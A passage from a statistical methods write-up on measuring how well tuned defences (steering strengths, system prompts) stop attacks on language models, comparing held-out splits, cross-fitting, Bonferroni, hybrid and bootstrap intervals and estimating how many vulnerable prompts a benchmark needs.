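This worked modestly well with a statistic Huang had fixed in advance, the validation loss a third of the way through training. With 50 runs per model, the interval for the difference between two models narrowed in eight of nine comparisons, by between 1.9% and 8.8%. With ten runs per model, it widened in all nine, because ten runs are too few to estimate the adjustment. Huang also split the 50 runs of a single model into two groups of 25, where the true difference is zero. The adjusted intervals wrongly excluded zero 5.2% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

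The logs contained at least 672 other statistics for each combination of model and dataset. Huang sorted them into five families and searched each family for the statistic most closely related to final accuracy. When the search used all 50 runs and only the size of the adjustment was cross-fitted, the best statistic seemed to reduce the variance in 44 of 45 cases. When Huang repeated the search inside each fold, the adjustment increased the variance in 39 of 45 cases. Each search inside a fold used ten fewer runs, which may explain a little of the difference, but most of the apparent benefit probably came from the leak of held-out runs into the search.

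Huang uses the unadjusted difference between the models as the estimate, so a poor adjustment affects only the width of the interval. A leak in a test of a defence is more serious than a poor adjustment because it raises the score itself.

Having to repeat every step also limits which defences a team can cross-fit. Someone who reads the failures and rewrites a system prompt would have to do so five times, each time forgetting what they learned in the other rounds. A held-out split is more practical for defences written by hand, because the team only has to choose a defence once.

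### What the pooled score estimates

Write $\hat s_{-k}$ for the setting that the team chooses without fold $F_k$. The cross-fitted score is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{CF}}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in F_k}\bigl(1-y_i(\hat s_{-k})\bigr)$$

Once the other folds are known, $\hat s_{-k}$ is a fixed setting and the results on $F_k$ are ordinary binomial data, as in the proof for a held-out split. Each fold's score is therefore an unbiased estimate of $\theta(\hat s_{-k})$, and with equal folds the pooled score estimates the average

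$$\bar\theta=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta(\hat s_{-k})$$

This is the average success rate of $K$ settings, each chosen using part of the data. It generally differs from $\theta(\hat s)$, the success rate of the final setting $\hat s$, which is chosen using all the prompts.

In the earlier case, one setting truly succeeds on 80% of vulnerable prompts and the other 11 on 60%. The chosen settings have an average true rate of 72% with two folds and 75% with four, while choosing on all 40 prompts gives 77%. The cross-fitted score therefore slightly underestimates the final setting's true rate on average, and more folds make the gap smaller. Another difference remains however many folds there are, because 77% is an average over possible choices and the team's final setting has a true rate of either 80% or 60%.

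*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) distinguishes between these quantities and gives results for two targets. One is the average over the models fitted in the $K$ rounds, which corresponds to $\bar\theta$. The other is the expected value of that average over all the datasets that researchers might have drawn.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, given the input measurements. Researchers would therefore learn just as much about their model by cross-validating another dataset with the same inputs and new outcomes. The proof covers only this kind of regression, but in simulations with logistic regression they found only a small correlation between the two errors.

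Researchers sometimes want an average over several choices. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, compare ways of finding directions in a model's activations that bring out a concept, such as expressions of trust. For every direction, they tried 14 steering strengths on 16 neutral opening phrases and selected the strength by five-fold cross-validation over the phrases. Testing a strength involves no fitting, so the folds matter only if they chose the strength on 12 or 13 phrases and scored it on the other three or four, which is presumably what they did. The score combines how strongly the concept appears with how fluent the text is.

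Shafran and Geva's new method restricts the search to directions that strongly affect the model's output, and it improved the median score by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. A choice based on a dozen phrases is noisy, but the comparison covers 50 concepts and is meant to rank methods rather than recommend a strength. Deploying a particular strength would require separate evidence for it. The folds also don't cover the choice of size for the restricted set of directions. They tried five sizes and show the largest in their main results, with the others in an appendix.

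*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error rate of a final image classifier by comparing it with a fold network, which is trained without one fold of the data. The final network can be wrong about an image only if the fold network is also wrong or the two disagree. The final network's error rate is therefore at most the fold network's error rate plus the rate of disagreement, which researchers can measure on unlabelled images.

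This is less useful for defences. To measure how often two defended models differ in outcome, a team would need new vulnerable prompts, but it could instead score the final defence directly on those prompts. The limits are also very loose for small folds. With five folds of eight prompts, even a defence that succeeded on all eight prompts in its fold would have an upper limit of 57% on its failure rate.

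If every fold chooses the same setting as the full set does, the pooled score is that setting's ordinary score on the 40 prompts. In the running example, this agreement happens mainly when one setting has been lucky in every fold, so it is not a sign that the score is reliable.

### Why the pooled results are not independent

The results on fold A help decide which setting the team scores on fold B, and vice versa, which links the two scores. A short calculation gives the size of this effect in the running example. The calculation is specific to this example and does not come from the literature.

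Suppose there are two equal folds and $m$ settings with the same true rate $\theta$ and independent outcomes. Let $a$ be the setting with the highest score on fold A and $b$ the setting with the highest score on fold B, with ties broken at random. The team scores $a$ on fold B and $b$ on fold A. Let $d$ be the expected amount by which the highest of the $m$ scores on one fold exceeds $\theta$.

With probability $1/m$, the same setting wins on both folds. In that case, the two scores the team pools are the highest on their folds, and each has an expected value of $\theta+d$.

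With probability $(m-1)/m$, the two folds have different winners. The team then scores $b$ on fold A, where $b$ did not win. The $m$ scores on fold A have an expected average of $\theta$. The winner's expected score is $d$ above $\theta$, so the other $m-1$ expected scores average $d/(m-1)$ below $\theta$. The same applies to $a$ on fold B.

Knowing which setting won on a fold gives no information about how high the winning score was, and the two folds are independent. The expected product of the two scores is therefore the product of their expected values in each case, and the covariance is

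$$\frac1m(\theta+d)^2+\frac{m-1}{m}\Bigl(\theta-\frac{d}{m-1}\Bigr)^2-\theta^2=\frac{d^2}{m-1}$$

For 12 settings and folds of 20 prompts, the binomial distribution gives $d=0.173$ and a covariance of 0.0027. Each fold's score has a variance of $0.6\times0.4/20=0.012$, so the variance of their average is

$$\frac{0.012}{2}+\frac{0.0027}{2}\approx0.0074$$

For 40 independent results, the variance would be 0.006. The dependence increases it by about 23%, or 24% with the normal approximation for $d$, so the 40 prompts give as much information as 32 or 33 independent ones. With a pooled score of 60%, a normal 95% interval runs from 43% to 77% instead of 45% to 75%.

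The wider interval is still not quite right, because the pooled score is not normally distributed. In one study out of 12, both folds choose the same setting and the pooled score averages 77%, while in the others it averages 58%. A Wilson interval that treats the 40 results as independent misses the true rate of 60% about 7% of the time, compared with 3.4% for a single setting fixed in advance. Most of the misses come from scores that are too high. Recalculating the Wilson interval as if there were 33 prompts doesn't help in this case, because possible scores are 2.5 points apart and both versions exclude 60% after 31 or more successes and after 17 or fewer.

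Under the normal approximation, the increase in variance for uncorrelated settings depends only on the number of settings. It is 36% for three settings, 24% for 12 and 10% for 50, because the same setting is rarely the best in two folds when there are many settings. Collecting more prompts narrows the interval but does not change these percentages. Correlation between the settings reduces them. If every pair of settings has a correlation of 0.5, the increase for 12 settings is about 12%.

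When one setting is clearly the best, both folds choose it every time, so the pooled score is its ordinary score on 40 prompts and the extra variance disappears. The dependence is a problem when the candidates are nearly equal, which a team can't easily rule out with a few dozen prompts.

With more than two folds, the tuning sets also overlap, so the simple formula no longer applies. With five folds, for example, any two tuning sets of 32 prompts share 24 prompts.

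### Intervals from cross-validation theory

For any number of folds, the variance of the pooled score depends on three numbers. Let $a_1$ be the variance of one result, $a_2$ the covariance of two results in the same fold, and $a_3$ the covariance of two results in different folds. With $r=n/K$ prompts in each fold, the formula that Bates and colleagues give amounts to

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{CF}})=\frac{a_1+(r-1)\,a_2+(n-r)\,a_3}{n}$$

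In the two-fold example, $a_1=0.24$, $a_2=0$ and $a_3=0.0027$. If the settings differed in quality, $a_2$ would be positive, because all the prompts in a fold share the setting the team chose for that fold. An ordinary interval assumes $a_2$ and $a_3$ are both zero.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation provides no unbiased estimate of this variance, so a team cannot get one by estimating the three numbers from the results. From one run, a team can calculate the average squared result, the average product of two results in the same fold, and the average product of two results in different folds. Their expected values are $a_1+\mu^2$, $a_2+\mu^2$ and $a_3+\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the expected score. With 40 prompts and two folds, the formula gives these averages weights of 1/40, 19/40 and 20/40. Those weights add up to 1, so the estimate is too large by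 $\mu^2$ on average, and cancelling the $\mu^2$ would take weights that add up to zero.

Researchers must therefore make an additional assumption or do more than one run. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, assume stability. When one tuning prompt is replaced with a new one and the defence is chosen again, the result on a further prompt may change. To calculate loss stability, they subtract the change in the defence's overall rate from that change, square the difference and take the average. If loss stability shrinks faster than $1/n$, the pooled score is approximately normal around $\bar\theta$ in large samples. A team with enough data can then ignore the dependence and, for pass-or-fail results, use the Wald interval around the pooled score.

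Choosing among equal settings is not stable in this sense. The top-scoring setting typically leads the runner-up by a number of prompts proportional to $\sqrt n$, so the chance that replacing a single prompt changes the winner falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. If one setting is truly better, that chance quickly becomes negligible as $n$ grows, and the condition holds. This agrees with the two-fold calculation, where the extra variance disappears only when there is a clear winner.

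Bayle and colleagues tested their intervals with ten folds on large datasets from particle physics and flight records. Coverage was close to 95% even at the smallest sample size, 700. They then deliberately made two learning methods less stable and tested whether one had a lower error than the other. Every test they tried except the one based on a single held-out set exceeded its nominal false-positive rate. Intervals for the error of a single method remained accurate, because the ordinary variation in a single error rate is large enough to hide the instability. A cross-fitted comparison of two defences may therefore be less reliable than a cross-fitted success rate for either.

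Other intervals are valid at every sample size, but they require stronger assumptions and can be extremely wide. In one regression experiment, the narrowest of these was 91 times as wide as the widest interval from Bayle and colleagues' method.

Bates and colleagues studied smaller samples, where the ordinary interval can fail badly. Their first example fitted a classifier to 90 samples with 1,000 measurements each, and only four of those measurements mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true value 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

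Their solution is also called nested cross-validation, but the inner loop serves to measure uncertainty rather than to tune the model:

1. Set one fold aside and cross-validate on the remaining folds to get an estimated error.
2. Fit the model on all the remaining folds and calculate its average error on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two figures.
4. Subtract the part of that squared difference that comes from the small size of the fold set aside, which is the variance of its results divided by their number.
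5. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions of the data, and average the results.

The average estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation, and its square root replaces the usual standard error after a small adjustment for sample size. Bates and colleagues used ten folds and 200 random divisions. They measured how often 90% intervals missed the true error of the final model:

| Samples | Measurements per sample | Lowest possible error | Ordinary interval misses | Nested interval misses | Width of nested interval relative to ordinary |
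|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 33% | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 20 | 23% | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 22% | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 22% | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| 90 | 1,000, correlated | 13% | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |

The nested intervals are much better, but they still miss somewhat too often with 90 samples and 1,000 measurements. Theory guarantees only that the estimated mean squared error is right on average, for a slightly smaller sample. The evidence for the intervals' coverage comes from simulations and two real datasets, with samples of at least 50 observations.

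The two papers don't contradict each other. Bayle and colleagues study the average error of the fold models, under stable methods and with at least 700 samples. Bates and colleagues study the error of the final model, and their hardest cases have far more measurements than samples. A team that chooses among 12 fixed settings has a milder problem. The true variance is about 1.23 times the variance used in the ordinary interval in the two-fold example, compared with 2.65 times in Bates and colleagues' first example. A steering vector fitted to 32 prompts in thousands of dimensions is closer to their hardest cases, so the ordinary interval could be far too narrow.

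The nested method also takes a lot of computation, with ten folds and 200 divisions requiring about 20,000 fits. That is trivial for a stored table of results from 12 settings but may be impractical if every fit means building a new defence and generating new responses.

### Choosing only on earlier folds

The dependence arises because each fold's results influence the choices for the others. In a sequential version of cross-fitting, each fold's results influence only the choices for later folds. The team puts the folds in random order, uses fold 1 to choose a setting, and scores that setting on fold 2. It then uses folds 1 and 2 to choose a setting to score on fold 3, and so on. With two folds, this is the same as a held-out split.

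Let $D_k$ be the difference between the score on fold $k$ and the true rate of the setting chosen for it. Given all the earlier folds, $D_k$ has an expected value of zero. For an earlier fold $j$, $D_j$ is already known at that point, so

$$E[D_jD_k]=E\bigl[D_j\,E[D_k\mid\text{earlier folds}]\bigr]=0$$

The errors are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. They form a martingale difference sequence, so a version of the central limit theorem applies to them.

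With five folds of eight, the team scores 32 of its 40 prompts. If all 12 settings have a true rate of 60%, the number of successes is exactly binomial, because each fold's results have the same distribution whichever setting the team chose. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals then have their usual coverage. The eight unscored prompts are about as many as two-fold cross-fitting effectively loses to dependence. The drawback is that the team makes its early choices from few prompts, the first from only eight. So when the settings differ, the pooled score comes from settings that are worse on average than those an ordinary five-fold rotation would choose.

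Luedtke and van der Laan introduced the sequential construction in 2016. They wanted to estimate how well patients would do under the best rule for assigning treatment, in cases where several rules might be equally good. Wager (2024), in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*, adapted it to test whether a treatment helps some people more than others. In each simulated trial of 1,000 people, a machine-learning method predicted who would benefit most, and a test on other folds checked whether the effect was really larger for them. Wager compared three ways to combine results from five folds, using 10,000 simulated trials for each row:

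| | Pooled as if independent | Median $p$-value | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real differences between people | 9.68% | 0.16% | 5.21% |
| Real differences | 83.40% | 21.14% | 65.52% |

The figures show how often each test found a difference at the 5% level. Pooling the folds as if they were independent nearly doubles the false-positive rate. The median is safe but detects few real differences. The sequential test detects about three times as many and keeps the false-positive rate close to 5%.

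Wager explains that the dependence is worst when there is no real signal, because the predictions then follow the noise in the training folds. The same happens when twelve settings are equally good. Wager also notes that the usual proof for cross-fitting in double machine learning fails here because it requires a target that varies smoothly with the distribution of the data. The success rate of the best setting does not vary smoothly at a tie, where a tiny change in the distribution can change which setting is best.

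The sequential result still depends on the random order of the folds. Chernozhukov, Demirer, Duflo and Fernández-Val, who had proposed the median method, replied in *Comment on "Sequential validation of treatment heterogeneity"* (2025) that researchers can repeat the sequential test over many random splits and combine the results. When they reran Wager's simulation with 100 splits, false positives became much rarer and the test detected more of the real differences. These simulations have 200 people per fold. With eight prompts per fold, the normal approximation behind the individual tests would be poor, so a team would do better to add up the successes and use a binomial interval.

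## The methods compared on the same 40 prompts

A team with 12 settings and 40 vulnerable prompts can hold out half the prompts or cross-fit. It can also use all 40 prompts both to choose a setting and to score it, then correct the result. A Bonferroni interval corrects for the number of settings. A hybrid interval also accounts for the winner's lead over the runner-up. A bootstrap correction repeats the choice many times on random resamples of the prompts.

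The table applies each method to the running example, in which all 12 settings have a true success rate of 60%. Each interval is calculated from a typical result: 29 successes in 40 for the winner scored on all the prompts, 24 in 40 for a cross-fitted score, and 12 in 20 for a held-out score.

| Method | Prompts for choosing / scoring | Whose success rate it estimates | Bias of the score | Typical 95% interval | Coverage | Model runs |
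|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of all prompts | 40 / the same 40 | Final setting | +12 points | 57–84% | 83% | 480 |
| Held-out split | 20 / the other 20 | Setting chosen on 20 | None | 39–78% | 96%, guaranteed | 260 |
| Two-fold cross-fitting | 20 / the other 20, both ways | Average of two choices | None | 45–74% | 93% | 480 |
| Five-fold cross-fitting | 32 / the other 8, five times | Average of five choices | None | 45–74% | No guarantee | 480 |
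| Cross-fitting, then fresh prompts | 40 / 20 new ones | Final setting | None | 39–78% | 96%, guaranteed | 500, plus 100 to screen |
| Bonferroni | 40 / the same 40 | Final setting | +12 points | 50–87% | 98%, guaranteed | 480 |
| Hybrid | 40 / the same 40 | Final setting | Close to none | 48–86% | About 95% in large samples | 480 |
| Bootstrap correction | About 25 / the other 15, many times | Average over many choices | None | About 40 points wide | Evidence from simulations only | 480 |

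"Guaranteed" means the Clopper–Pearson version of the interval has at least 95% coverage whatever the true rates are. The other figures are for Wilson intervals where possible. The run counts exclude the first screening of 200 prompts and the fresh undefended run.

Cross-fitting followed by a test on new prompts takes the most work but gives an unbiased score for the setting the team will deploy. The cross-fitted score needs no runs beyond those used to choose the setting. The team can use it to decide whether a confirmatory test is worth the extra screening, and drop the defence if the score is poor. Going ahead only when the score is good doesn't bias the final result, because the new prompts played no part in the decision.

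### Allowing for the number of settings

Suppose the team computes an interval for each of its 12 settings and gives each interval a $5\%/12\approx0.42\%$ chance of missing the true rate. The chance that at least one misses is then at most 5%, because it can't exceed the sum of the 12 separate chances. If none misses, the winning setting's interval contains its true rate, whichever setting wins. These are called simultaneous intervals, and the Bonferroni correction used here is the simplest way to get them.

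The only change to the Wilson formula is that $z$ rises from 1.96 to 2.87. For a winner with 29 successes in 40, the interval runs from 49.8% to 87.5%. Its width is 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for the held-out interval from 20 prompts. In the running example, the interval misses the true rate only when the winner scores 33 or more, which happens 2.4% of the time.

The two intervals have nearly the same width, but the Bonferroni interval is higher, with a lower limit of 50% compared with 39% for the typical held-out interval. A team that wants to claim a minimum success rate therefore does better with the Bonferroni interval here. The true rate of 60% is usually in the lower part of that interval, because luck has raised the winner's score. Widening the interval doesn't remove this bias, so the cross-fitted score, which comes from the same 480 results, is a better single estimate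 than the winner's 72%.

With 12 settings, this advantage in width has almost disappeared. When the scores are equal, a Bonferroni interval from all the prompts is narrower than an ordinary interval from half of them only if the list has eight settings or fewer. In the example, the interval for 12 settings is still slightly narrower because a score of 72% has a smaller standard error than a score of 60%.

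Bonferroni intervals can also be wider than necessary when settings tend to succeed on the same prompts. Arawjo criticises their use in AI evaluation for this reason, since the conditions usually share test items. A simultaneous interval can instead use the distribution of the largest error among the correlated scores. If every pair of settings has a correlation of 0.5, this lowers $z$ only modestly, from 2.87 to about 2.77.

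The calculation requires a list of settings that the team fixed before seeing any results. It doesn't work for a steering vector computed from the 40 prompts, because the team would have to allow for every vector the method could have produced, and no such list exists. Counting the fitted vector as one setting would ignore the fitting. A system prompt that someone rewrites after reading the failures has the same problem.

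The source of the vector matters more than the type of defence. If the team computes its vectors from other data, such as public pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then four layers at three strengths give 12 settings that are fixed independently of the 40 vulnerable prompts, and a Bonferroni interval over those 12 is valid.

### Using the gap to the runner-up

A Bonferroni interval is equally wide whether the winner is one prompt ahead or ten, even though a setting that is far ahead probably didn't win by luck. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops intervals that take the size of the lead into account. They were designed for decisions such as picking the best policy from a randomised trial, where the chosen policy tends to do worse in the follow-up than it did in the trial.

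Their conditional interval is easiest to follow when the settings are independent. Let $x_1$ be the winner's score and $x_2$ the runner-up's. Given that this setting won, its score had to be at least $x_2$. The lower limit is therefore the true rate $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\frac{P(X\ge x_1\mid\theta)}{P(X\ge x_2\mid\theta)}=0.025$$

where $X$ is a normal variable with mean $\theta$ and the winner's estimated standard error. Setting the ratio to 0.975 gives the upper limit. Setting it to 0.5 gives a corrected estimate that is too high half the time and too low half the time.

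For a winner with 29 successes in 40, this calculation gives:

| Runner-up's successes | Corrected estimate | Conditional interval | Hybrid interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 72% | 55–86% | 54–87% |
| 27 | 68% | 35–86% | 48–86% |
| 28 | 61% | Below 0 to 85% | 48–85% |

The correction changes very little when the runner-up is five prompts behind, but when it is only one behind, the conditional interval has no useful lower limit. We would expect a narrow win from a setting of almost any quality that got a lucky score, so the data can't rule out very low rates. Near-ties are common in the running example, where the expected scores of the winner and runner-up are about 29 and 27.5.

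The hybrid interval fixes this by starting from a simultaneous interval with a higher confidence level, 99.5% here. It then applies the conditional calculation only to true rates within that interval, with a small adjustment to keep the overall coverage at 95%. The result is never wider than the 99.5% simultaneous interval. However, its coverage is correct only on average over all the possible winners, whereas the conditional interval's coverage is correct separately for the cases in which each particular setting wins.

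Andrews and colleagues tested the methods on a fundraising experiment with 50,083 people and 37 versions of a letter, including a control. The best letter raised \$1.52 per person and the next best \$1.51. The ordinary 95% interval for the best letter ran from \$0.83 to \$2.20. The conditional interval ran from −\$47.66 to \$1.42, and the hybrid from \$0.19 to \$1.47.

They also drew 10,000 artificial datasets from the real one and treated the original averages as the truth:

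| Interval | Coverage | Median width |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | \$1.88 |
| Simultaneous | 100% | \$3.08 |
| Conditional | 97% | \$5.91 |
| Hybrid | 97% | \$2.56 |

The winner's ordinary score was too high in almost every dataset, by a median of \$0.61, even though its interval had 92% coverage. The hybrid estimate was too low by a median of \$0.18. Andrews and colleagues attribute this to the normal approximation, which works poorly here because each letter went to about 930 people but drew only about 20 donations. The approximation would have a similar problem with 40 pass-or-fail prompts. If the winner scored 40 out of 40, its estimated standard error would be zero and the method would fail.

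The method also requires a fixed, finite list of settings, which again excludes fitted defences. The team also needs the variances and covariances of all the scores. For 12 settings tested on the same prompts, that means estimating 78 numbers from 40 prompts.

A simpler test works for independent settings. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that the winner passes at level $\alpha$ if its $p$-value is at most $\alpha$ times the runner-up's. Suppose the null hypothesis for each setting is that it succeeds on no more than half of vulnerable prompts. A score of 29 in 40 has a one-sided $p$-value of 0.0032. If the runner-up scored 24, its $p$-value is 0.134, and 5% of that is 0.0067, so the winner passes. If the runner-up scored 27, the threshold is 0.001 and the winner fails. The Bonferroni version multiplies 0.0032 by 12 to get 0.039, so the winner passes regardless of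 the runner-up's score.

Andrews and colleagues object that ordinary sample splitting wastes information, because the held-out interval doesn't use the tuning half's evidence about the chosen setting. They derive intervals that use this evidence and are better than the usual ones for the same choice. However, a held-out binomial interval needs no normal approximation or covariances, and with so few prompts, that simplicity is probably worth some lost precision.

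### Repeating the choice on resampled prompts

Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, proposed a correction that needs only a table of results, with a row for each prompt and a column for each setting:

1. Draw 40 rows at random with replacement.
2. Choose the setting with the best score on the drawn rows.
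3. Score that setting on the rows that were never drawn.
4. Repeat several hundred times and average the scores.

A typical draw contains about 25 different prompts, which leaves about 15 for scoring. In each round the team chooses a setting on the drawn prompts and scores it on the rest, as it would with a held-out split, so the average score is an unbiased estimate of the success rate of settings chosen this way. A choice based on 25 prompts is slightly worse than one based on all 40, so the average tends to understate the final setting's success rate when the settings differ.

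The method also works for fitted defences, provided that no vector is tested on a prompt used to fit it. The team cross-validates each setting to fill in the table, then resamples the table without refitting. With 12 settings and five folds, this takes 61 fits, including the final one. Nested cross-validation takes 306 because it repeats cross-validation within every fold. If the 12 settings are fixed, nothing needs fitting and both methods use the same 480 stored results.

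Tsamardinos and colleagues simulated tables with 20 to 1,000 samples and 50 to 2,000 settings, with 500 repetitions of each combination. When the average true accuracy was 60%, the best setting's ordinary cross-validated score was up to 17 percentage points too high. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap correction gave estimates that were lower than nested cross-validation's by 1.3 points on average and by 3.4 points in the worst case, with 20 samples. An earlier correction by Tibshirani and Tibshirani, which estimates the bias from differences within each fold, still gave inflated scores with 20 or 40 samples and overcorrected with 60 or more.

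The method's interval is the middle 95% of the scores from the individual rounds. Each score comes from only about 15 prompts, so the scores vary a lot. A rough variance calculation for the running example gives an interval about 40 points wide. This variation probably explains why, in tests on real datasets with 610 settings, the intervals were wider than necessary with 20 samples. They became more accurate with 100 samples, but with 500 they failed on two of the nine datasets, where the final model was usually better than the upper limit.

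No theorem guarantees the coverage of these intervals. Andrews and colleagues point out that a bootstrap can fail in this kind of problem however large the sample is. The bootstrap implicitly estimates the gap between the winner and the other settings, and the data can't determine a small gap precisely enough.

*Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) uses resampling for a different purpose, to estimate the standard error of a cross-validated score. The method resamples the original data and repeats the cross-validation on each resample. Because a resample contains fewer distinct observations than the original, the variation between resamples tends to be too large, so the method shrinks the standard error to compensate. A team could apply this to a cross-fitted score, but it would have to keep copies of a prompt in the same fold. Otherwise it would use the same prompt for both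 choosing and scoring.

### How large the errors are in practice

Studies of brain imaging and genetics often have a few dozen participants, so researchers in those fields have measured how well these methods work on small samples. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, simulated data from two groups that a classifier could tell apart 75% of the time. He compared each classifier's cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new samples. The differences between the two fell within these limits 90% of the time:

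| Samples | Error of cross-validated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

For 40 samples, interpolation gives about ±14 points. A simple binomial calculation for 100 samples gives ±7 points, which Varoquaux describes as a best case because it leaves out the variation from training the classifier. This extra variation is relevant to fitted steering vectors. It was smaller for a choice among 12 fixed settings, where the two-fold calculation gave a standard error about 11% above the binomial one.

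Many researchers instead compute error bars from the spread of the scores across folds. Varoquaux found that these error bars were too small, at best 0.7 times the correct size. In the earlier five-fold example, the fold scores were 5, 4, 6, 5 and 4 out of 8, which gives a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. The binomial formula gives 7.7 points for 24 successes in 40, and even that is slightly too small because the folds are dependent.

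Varoquaux also tested how much the choice of method can inflate a result when there is no real effect. He took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every second session, so that no method should have done better than 50%. He ran almost 50 standard analysis methods on these data. With all 12 sessions, their scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The highest score was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. The sessions were not independent samples, so these numbers don't carry over to prompts. But with four sessions, a researcher who reported only the best method would have claimed a strong result even though the labels were meaningless.

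Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, compared validation methods on random noise with 20 to 1,000 samples. They picked the most useful of 50 measurements, tuned a classifier and estimated its accuracy, which should have been 50%. A held-out split and nested cross-validation both gave about 50% at every sample size. When they picked the measurements and tuned the classifier on all the data before cross-validating, the estimate was too high even with 1,000 samples.

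They then tested the two steps separately. Picking the measurements on all the data caused much more bias than tuning on all the data, which caused hardly any with the simpler of their two classifiers. This suggests that a team with a fitted defence should worry most about computing the steering vector from prompts it will later score, and less about tuning a strength or threshold on them. The result depends on how much each step can adapt to the data. Vabalas and colleagues note that tuning could matter more in procedures that rely less on picking measurements.

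An unbiased method can still give little information about the defence a team ends up with. *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* reports an experiment with genetic data from 295 breast cancer patients. In each of 10,000 repetitions, researchers drew 50 patients, trained a classifier on them, estimated its error by leaving out one patient at a time, and measured its true error on the remaining 245. The estimated and true errors were almost unrelated, so a low estimate did not indicate an unusually good classifier. Bates and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression. Both studies used fitted models, which vary more from sample to sample than a choice from a short list. Both results support measuring a fitted defence on new prompts before deploying it.

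### Which method suits which case

The best method depends on how many settings there are, how much they differ and how many prompts are available. This table gives typical 95% intervals for four cases:

| Case | Held-out half | Bonferroni | Cross-fitting, Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 prompts, one setting at 90% and eleven at 60% | 70–97% | 69–97% | 77–96% |
| 40 prompts, twelve settings at 60% | 39–78% | 50–87% | 45–74% |
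| 40 prompts, 200 settings at 60% | 39–78% | 51–94% | 45–74% |
| 15 prompts, twelve settings at 60% | 25–84% | 43–95% | 36–80% |

**When one setting is clearly best**, five-fold cross-fitting works best. It selects the 90% setting in almost every fold, so the pooled score is close to that setting's ordinary score on all 40 prompts. Its interval is 19 points wide, compared with 27 or 28 for the Bonferroni and held-out intervals. The Bonferroni interval is wider because it corrects for eleven other settings that had almost no chance of being selected, and the held-out interval is wider because it uses only half the prompts. The hybrid interval would also be fairly narrow, but its normal approximation is poor at success rates this high.

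**Twelve settings are equally good.** The Bonferroni interval gives the highest lower limit, and the cross-fitted score is the better estimate. The cross-fitted interval looks narrower, but it misses the true rate 7% of the time.

This assumes that the settings succeed on different prompts. Steering strengths of 1.30 and 1.35 might give the same result on nearly every prompt. Twelve settings this similar would have similar scores, and the best might succeed on 25 of the 40 prompts. Its Bonferroni interval would run from 40% to 80%, about the same as the held-out interval. Tuning could gain very little in this case, so the team would do better to pick one of the 12 in advance and score it on all 40 prompts.

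With 200 settings, a held-out split is the safest choice. Its interval is the same as with 12 settings, and it takes 4,020 runs instead of the 8,000 needed to test every setting on all 40 prompts.

The Bonferroni interval is now 43 points wide, though its lower limit of 51% is still higher than the held-out interval's. That limit depends on the settings' outcomes being independent, which lets luck raise the winner's score to 32 out of 40. If most of the settings succeed on the same prompts and the winner scores 26, the lower limit falls to 37%. In a search over 200 settings, the team is also likely to add some after seeing early results, and a Bonferroni interval doesn't account for that.

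Two-fold cross-fitting has a different problem. Its pooled score nearly always averages results from two different settings, so it is of limited use to a team that wants to deploy one. The dependence between folds adds only about 4% to the variance.

The team should not tune on the vulnerable prompts, because there are only 15. Splitting them would leave seven or eight for the final score, and an interval computed from seven is about 59 percentage points wide. If the team picks a setting in advance, perhaps from published work or by tuning on another benchmark, it can score that setting on all 15. With nine successes, the interval runs from 36% to 80%. The cross-fitted interval in the table has the same endpoints, but this one has its proper coverage and describes a single setting.

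The team loses little by giving up tuning. If one setting had a success rate of 80% and the other eleven had 60%, testing on 15 prompts would identify the best setting only about half the time. Even if a setting succeeded on all 15 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would still be 18%.

### How many prompts are needed

The number of scored prompts needed for a margin of error $h$ follows from the normal approximation:

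$$n=\frac{z^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{h^2}$$

For a success rate of 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, $n=1.96^2\times0.24/0.01\approx92$. These are vulnerable prompts, so the benchmark has to be much larger:

| Margin of error | Scored vulnerable prompts | Benchmark prompts if 20% fail | Benchmark prompts if 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±15 points | 41 | 205 | 820 |
| ±10 points | 92 | 460 | 1,840 |
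| ±5 points | 369 | 1,845 | 7,380 |

The table counts only the prompts needed for the final score. A team that also wants 40 vulnerable prompts for tuning needs 132 vulnerable prompts in total for a margin of 10 points. That requires 660 benchmark prompts if the attack success rate is 20%, and 2,640 if it is 5%. If the team instead chooses among 12 settings and scores on the same prompts with a Bonferroni interval, $z$ rises to 2.87 and it needs about 197 vulnerable prompts for the same margin.

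Of the four public datasets listed earlier, only AdvBench would provide 92 vulnerable prompts at an attack success rate of 20%, and none would at 5%. A team testing a defence on a fairly safe model therefore has to combine benchmarks, write new prompts or accept a wider interval.

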